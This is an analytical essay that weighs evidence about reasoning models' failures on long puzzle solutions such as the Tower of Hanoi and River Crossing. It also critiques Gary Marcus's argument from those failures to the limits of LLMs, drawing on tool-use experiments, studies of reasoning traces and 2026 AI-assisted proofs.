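If the model gets one answer in a thousand wrong and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves. The whole solution has about a 99.9% chance of being perfect, compared with effectively zero without voting. Voting works this well only if the model makes different mistakes each time. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong in both runs, though one move in the full solution needed 18 rounds of voting.

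Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move barely changed as they added disks to the tower. So a single move is no harder on a big tower when the model sees only the current position. Together with Claude's early mistakes on eight disks, this suggests that the trouble comes from handling the whole solution in one long response. The experiment doesn't show that a model can manage a million moves alone, because the researchers chose the method and divided up the task, and an ordinary program kept track of the position.

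### Puzzles that need a search

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable River Crossing puzzles. It reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that held four, but had the most trouble with only four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

With a boat for four, the solver can repeat the same two trips, so a solution for 100 pairs takes 197 trips but follows one simple routine. With five pairs and a boat for three, no such routine works, and the solver has to find one of very few safe sequences. Gemini's results are therefore good evidence that reasoning models can carry out a long, repetitive solution, and that a short one can be harder to find. The paper's explanation of the difficult cases is muddled, because it describes puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three as easier, although they have no solution under its own rule.

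The models Apple tested failed at solvable River Crossing puzzles with three pairs, so the researchers overstate their case when they say that the failures depended on the impossible puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the puzzles that use a boat for two, including those with three pairs, but Apple did not test that model.

### Writing a program instead

Asking a model for a program instead of a list of moves also separates knowing the method from executing it. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy", with answers under 5,000 tokens, but gives no scores and admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result is believable because the standard program is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks. For the same reason, it shows only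 that the models know the method, which they may have memorized.

River Crossing is a better test of this kind, because the models are less likely to know a ready-made answer. Khan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini, working only in text, failed with five pairs and a boat for three, and sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. When it could write and run Python code, it solved that puzzle and another with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first plan for the larger puzzle was wrong, but it discovered this by running a simulation and switched to a plan that worked. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, also had Python and solved the smaller puzzles, but it submitted a flawed plan for 20 pairs without noticing the flaw.

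The 20-pair solution is a less striking reversal than Khan and colleagues suggest, because the boat for four makes that puzzle easier in an important way, and Gemini solved one five times larger without tools. The fair comparison is the five-pair puzzle, which o4-mini failed in text but solved with a program that searched through the possible crossings instead of just writing out a known answer. The experiment shows that o4-mini could describe the search correctly but couldn't carry it out reliably in text. Whether success with tools counts as reasoning is a separate dispute. The experiment consists of individual sessions, so there are no success rates to compare.

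### Tests of later models

Newer models still did better with tools. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models on 44 kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi, and excluded problems whose answers wouldn't fit within a model's output limit. Without tools, GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by 16.81%, and the accuracy of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller version, fell by 43.95%. These figures cover all the problems together, so they don't show the size at which newer models start to fail on any of Apple's puzzles.

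Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, came closer to repeating Apple's study. They tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2 and three other models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. They report that accuracy was high on small puzzles and then fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, and that longer reasoning didn't reliably help. If that holds up, better models still collapse, but on larger puzzles.

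The paper by Utsho and colleagues has some careless mistakes, such as a worked example of a water-jug puzzle that stops one step before the target. More seriously, they propose that a model that really reasons should get worse gradually, and that an abrupt fall is a sign of pattern matching. Yet they also use p^T to explain why accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi should collapse sharply, and that formula applies just as well to a model that understands the method perfectly and occasionally slips.

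## Gary Marcus's argument from the puzzles to the limits of LLMs

In "A knockout blow for LLMs?", Gary Marcus argued that the collapse in Apple's charts showed why LLMs are not a direct route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as broadly competent as a person. This is a much larger conclusion than that the models have trouble with long lists of moves. Many people learned of Apple's results through this essay. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus put its readership at well over 150,000, the most for any post in his newsletter. The Guardian ran an adaptation, and the ACM, a professional society for computer scientists, reposted the original.

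### From distribution shift to AGI

Marcus starts from a claim he has made since 1998: neural networks, the kind of system behind LLMs, do well on cases like those in their training data and badly on others. The difference between the two sets of cases is called distribution shift. Suppose a small network learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, and so end in 0. A person who sees 1010 copied as 1010 will guess that 1011 should be copied as 1011. A simple network usually gets the last digit wrong, because it was only trained to write a 0 there. Marcus's 1998 paper reported similar failures in simple mathematics and sentence prediction. A year later, he published an experiment in which seven-month-old infants extrapolated in a way that the networks of the time could not.

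Developers hoped that reasoning models would overcome the weaknesses of ordinary LLMs, but in Apple's tests the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi. Marcus notes that Herbert Simon solved the puzzle with an AI program in 1957 and that first-semester students now solve it routinely. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple paper's two lead authors, told Marcus that even giving the models the algorithm did not help, and that their "process is not logical and intelligent".

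Marcus concluded that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote". He still expected LLMs to remain useful for coding, brainstorming and writing for at least a decade, and he thought other kinds of neural network might get further.

The comparison with 1957 is rhetorically effective, but it is a weak argument because we can learn little about how general a system is from how well it carries out an easily programmed procedure. A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi perfectly may be unable to do anything else, and a pocket calculator multiplies better than almost any mathematician.

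### A familiar puzzle is an odd case of distribution shift

The Tower of Hanoi is one of the best-known puzzles in computing, and Marcus himself points out that code for solving it is widely available online. If models fail mainly on unfamiliar material, they should have done best on it.

Marcus could reasonably answer that the web has plenty of short programs and three-disk examples but very few written-out lists of 255 moves, so length itself is a shift from the training data. But the run in which GPT-4.1-mini solved a 20-disk tower one move at a time counts against a broader version of the claim. Such a tower has 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible positions, and training data can't have included more than a tiny share of them. With the method in its prompt, the model could apply a rule to positions it had almost certainly never seen.

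River Crossing fits Marcus's account better, because a solver that understood the rules could do well without being given one of the puzzle's familiar names.

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most leading models, so critics may decide that a case was outside the training distribution just because the model got it wrong. Used this way, the explanation can account for any failure after the fact but can't help predict one. Marcus raises the same difficulty about successes when he says that outsiders can never know whether a bigger model has really improved or has been trained on the specific problem.

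### Whether a failed procedure means no reasoning

Lawrence Chan, the METR researcher who reran part of Apple's test, argued that even if LLMs could never carry out thousands of steps by hand without a mistake, this wouldn't show that they can't reason in general. Many critics treat reasoning as something a system either has or lacks, so after a single failure to follow a simple algorithm, they see everything else the system does as memorization. People would fail that test too. They catch balls without solving differential equations, and most mathematicians rely on intuition and don't write out formal proofs. Chan thinks the interesting question is how well a model's learned shortcuts carry over to problems that matter.

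This objection to Marcus's last step is right, because a system can understand a method and still lose its place while carrying it out. The models mostly seem to have done that on the Tower of Hanoi. The River Crossing failures are harder to explain this way, but failures on one kind of puzzle are weak evidence for a conclusion about AGI.

Chan also placed the Apple paper among about sixty years of claims about what neural networks can't do. In the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single-layer network can't compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They were correct, but networks with more layers can compute it. Chan therefore wants anyone who claims a fundamental limit to provide a mathematical proof or a strong empirical trend, and to explain why further research won't remove the limit. Apple's four puzzles don't meet that standard.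 The history is weaker evidence against Marcus, because he could be right even if earlier sceptics were wrong.

### What reasoning traces are evidence of

A second argument in Marcus's essay comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who disputes that a reasoning trace shows how the model reached its answer. Marcus also credits him as perhaps the first to find that a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, fails in the way Apple described.

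The doubt about traces has good experimental support, much of it collected in Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model's performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. A model that the lab trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then gave the right answer. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley studied openly available reasoning models and found that 30% to 60% of the steps in their traces had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

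These findings weaken one piece of Marcus's evidence. Mirzadeh based his verdict on what the Apple team had observed in the models' "thoughts". If a tidy trace doesn't prove that a model reasoned logically, a muddled one doesn't prove that it didn't. Apple's accuracy scores are unaffected because they don't depend on the traces.

By 2026, Kambhampati was making a narrower claim than Marcus had. He told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times" and that he objects to the explanations people give for the models' success. His working hypothesis is that models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this account, the trace works like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter. In his view, Apple had found the models' "inference horizon", the point beyond which their training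 no longer lets them follow the steps. Newer models appear to have pushed that point further out, though unevenly, which suggests that it moves with training and is not a fundamental barrier.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejected even this reading. He called Apple's results "wrong", blamed a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. But a training quirk would explain the results without making them wrong, and the article gives no scores to support his claim about newer models. Bubeck also said that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, and that anyone could read the chain of thought behind its best-known proof. OpenAI had instead released a rewritten summary, which is poor evidence of how the model worked.

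### People fail at eight disks too

Marcus conceded in the essay that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but answered that we built computers and calculators to do long, tedious jobs reliably. He wants AGI to combine human adaptability with the reliability of a machine. He later accused his critics of a bait and switch, saying that companies that had promised to revolutionize the world were now asking for credit because humans make errors too.

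This doesn't answer the critics' objection, though it is a reasonable demand to make of a product. A system that loses its place after fifty steps shouldn't run a power grid. The critics mention people because people who fail at the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi can still reason, so the same failure can't show that a model doesn't. Chan readily conceded that AGI in Marcus's sense requires flawless long calculations, but wrote that people have another kind of general intelligence that doesn't, and that part of it is noticing when to write a program instead of doing the job by hand.

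Marcus adds that people often fail for lack of memory, an excuse that LLMs "with gigabytes of memory" shouldn't have. But those gigabytes store what a model learned in training, and the task needs a different kind of memory. To keep track of the disks, the model has to find the right place in its own long list of nearly identical moves, and Raju and Netrapalli think this causes the errors.

Marcus is more persuasive about bigger models. He grants that they may do better but says that nobody can tell in advance which model is big enough for which problem. A model that succeeds at six disks and collapses by eight misleads users into thinking it has mastered the puzzle, so they have to test everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results support him, because nobody could have predicted from its accuracy at seven disks how badly it would do at eight. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on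 these systems, whether or not the failure point moves with each new model. The failure point did seem to vary. In comments on the ACM's copy of Marcus's essay, one reader reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved eight disks, and another that a chatbot had solved nine. These were single successes, possibly with help from code.

The programmer Simon Willison wasn't interested in whether LLMs lead to AGI. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, a short post named after the Marcus essay it links to, Willison (2025) wrote that he cared about whether LLMs have useful applications today, once you understand their limitations. He said reasoning models could solve many problems that earlier LLMs couldn't, and that they became more interesting when combined with tools. Marcus replied that he could accept that LLMs have some use and still dispute claims that AGI is imminent. That is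 fair, but it doesn't make the Tower of Hanoi results a concern for Willison, who was asking about usefulness.

### Whether tools count

Models that fail to write out a solution can often write a program that produces it. Marcus calls this "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", which combines neural networks with symbolic, rule-based methods such as code and logic. He has advocated this combination for decades. He also defends Apple's decision to forbid code by comparing it to a calculus exam, where the teacher could get the integral from software but wants to find out whether the student understands integration.

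The comparison works for a student's first few integrals, but setting 255 nearly identical ones in a row and failing students for any slip would mostly test patience. Marcus argues more convincingly that fetching known code without understanding it won't help with new problems. This criticism applies to the Tower of Hanoi, but less to River Crossing, where o4-mini's program had to search for the answer.

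Chan asked why anyone should judge the model alone when ordinary chat apps already give it a code interpreter and internet access. The answer depends on the claim. Apple wanted to know how models explore a problem unaided, so it made sense to take their tools away. But a forecast about AGI concerns the systems people will build, and those have tools. Marcus uses Apple's result for models without tools to support such a forecast.

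In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), Marcus applied the neurosymbolic label to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He pointed to its leaked source code, which included a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, made up largely of if-then rules. He took this as "massive vindication" and wrote that calling code at all means asking symbolic AI to do an important part of the work. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) describe the neurosymbolic approach as a "broad church" and argue against the idea that scaling is all you need.

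Marcus's definition of neurosymbolic AI has become so broad that it is hard to find a system it excludes. Every commercial LLM runs inside ordinary software, so almost any success confirms his view, even when the LLM wrote the code. His practical advice, to surround models with reliable programs, has held up well, but it doesn't settle how much of the reasoning the LLM can do.

### Already solved problems

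In June 2025, Marcus endorsed a software engineer's description of LLMs as "decent solvers of already solved problems". He cited a new coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, on which models scored zero on the hard problems once its designers had controlled for contamination.

The description was out of date within a year. In May 2026, about a year after models had been giving up on lists of a thousand disk moves, an OpenAI reasoning model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had proposed the conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, 80 years earlier. Marcus published an account by the computer scientist Cal Newport in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*. Mathematicians found the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning and rewrote it as a shorter proof. Most people who had worked on the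 problem believed the conjecture and had tried to prove it. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who reviewed the full output, said that such models persevere with approaches that people dismiss, with "superhuman levels of patience" and a knowledge of many techniques.

Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" and complained that OpenAI hadn't said how many attempts failed: "we have a numerator but not a denominator". The number of failures matters for judging the model's reliability, but it doesn't affect whether the problem had already been solved.

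More proofs followed, many of them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. In September, OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid motion can "blow up", giving infinite speeds, and Scientific American reported that the company had certified the proof in Lean. After OpenAI released hundreds of further results in October, Marcus (2026) ruled out much less than he had in June 2025, writing in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the new system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no generality.

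On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, put the proof at 17.4 million lines of Lean. The title mocks the dismissal of LLMs as "stochastic parrots". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, mathlib, had verified the proof.

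Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but said it didn't mean AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided the work over months. He and Claude had relied on Lean and on mathlib, which holds over two million lines of mathematics that people had already put into checkable form. Few other fields have a comparable resource. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that didn't carry over to much else.

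Alpöge's guidance is a good reason not to say that AI did this alone. But it doesn't make the line about solved problems right, because a system that could only repeat known solutions would have been little help with this one, however good its guide. The chess comparison is also weak, because Deep Blue only played chess, while Claude also runs the coding agent that Marcus had called the biggest advance since the LLM.

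His point about Lean is the strongest of the three. In July, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI couldn't yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler. A proof checker rejects the filler, catching errors before they spoil later steps, roughly as voting did for the 20-disk tower. But Lean doesn't produce the argument, and symbolic checking can't explain every success. Newport stressed how little extra machinery the unit distance result had needed, and Bubeck dismissed the suggestion that Lean had been involved.

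Others disagreed about the value of the Riemann proof. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember it as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken humans in arguably their hardest mental endeavour. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to give people insight, and that the AI proofs haven't. It is reasonable to want insight from mathematics, but a proof that people can't follow may still have taken a lot of reasoning to find.

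### Reliability in late 2026

Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up much better than the line about solved problems. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether models answer simple questions consistently when the questions are repeated or changed slightly. Levytam (2026) reports in *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* that leading models still make mistakes on it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could do very well on visual puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts, and told Quanta Magazine that people need right answers for the right reasons to trust these systems. Marcus (2026) wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that models remain poor at following instructions, though he offered no measurements. He admitted one mistake, about how long the high valuations of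 AI companies would last.

This uneven performance supports Marcus's warning that success on an easy test doesn't guarantee success on the next one. It also undermines his inference from the Tower of Hanoi. When a model can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still get simple questions wrong, failure at an easy task is a poor guide to what it can do on a hard one.
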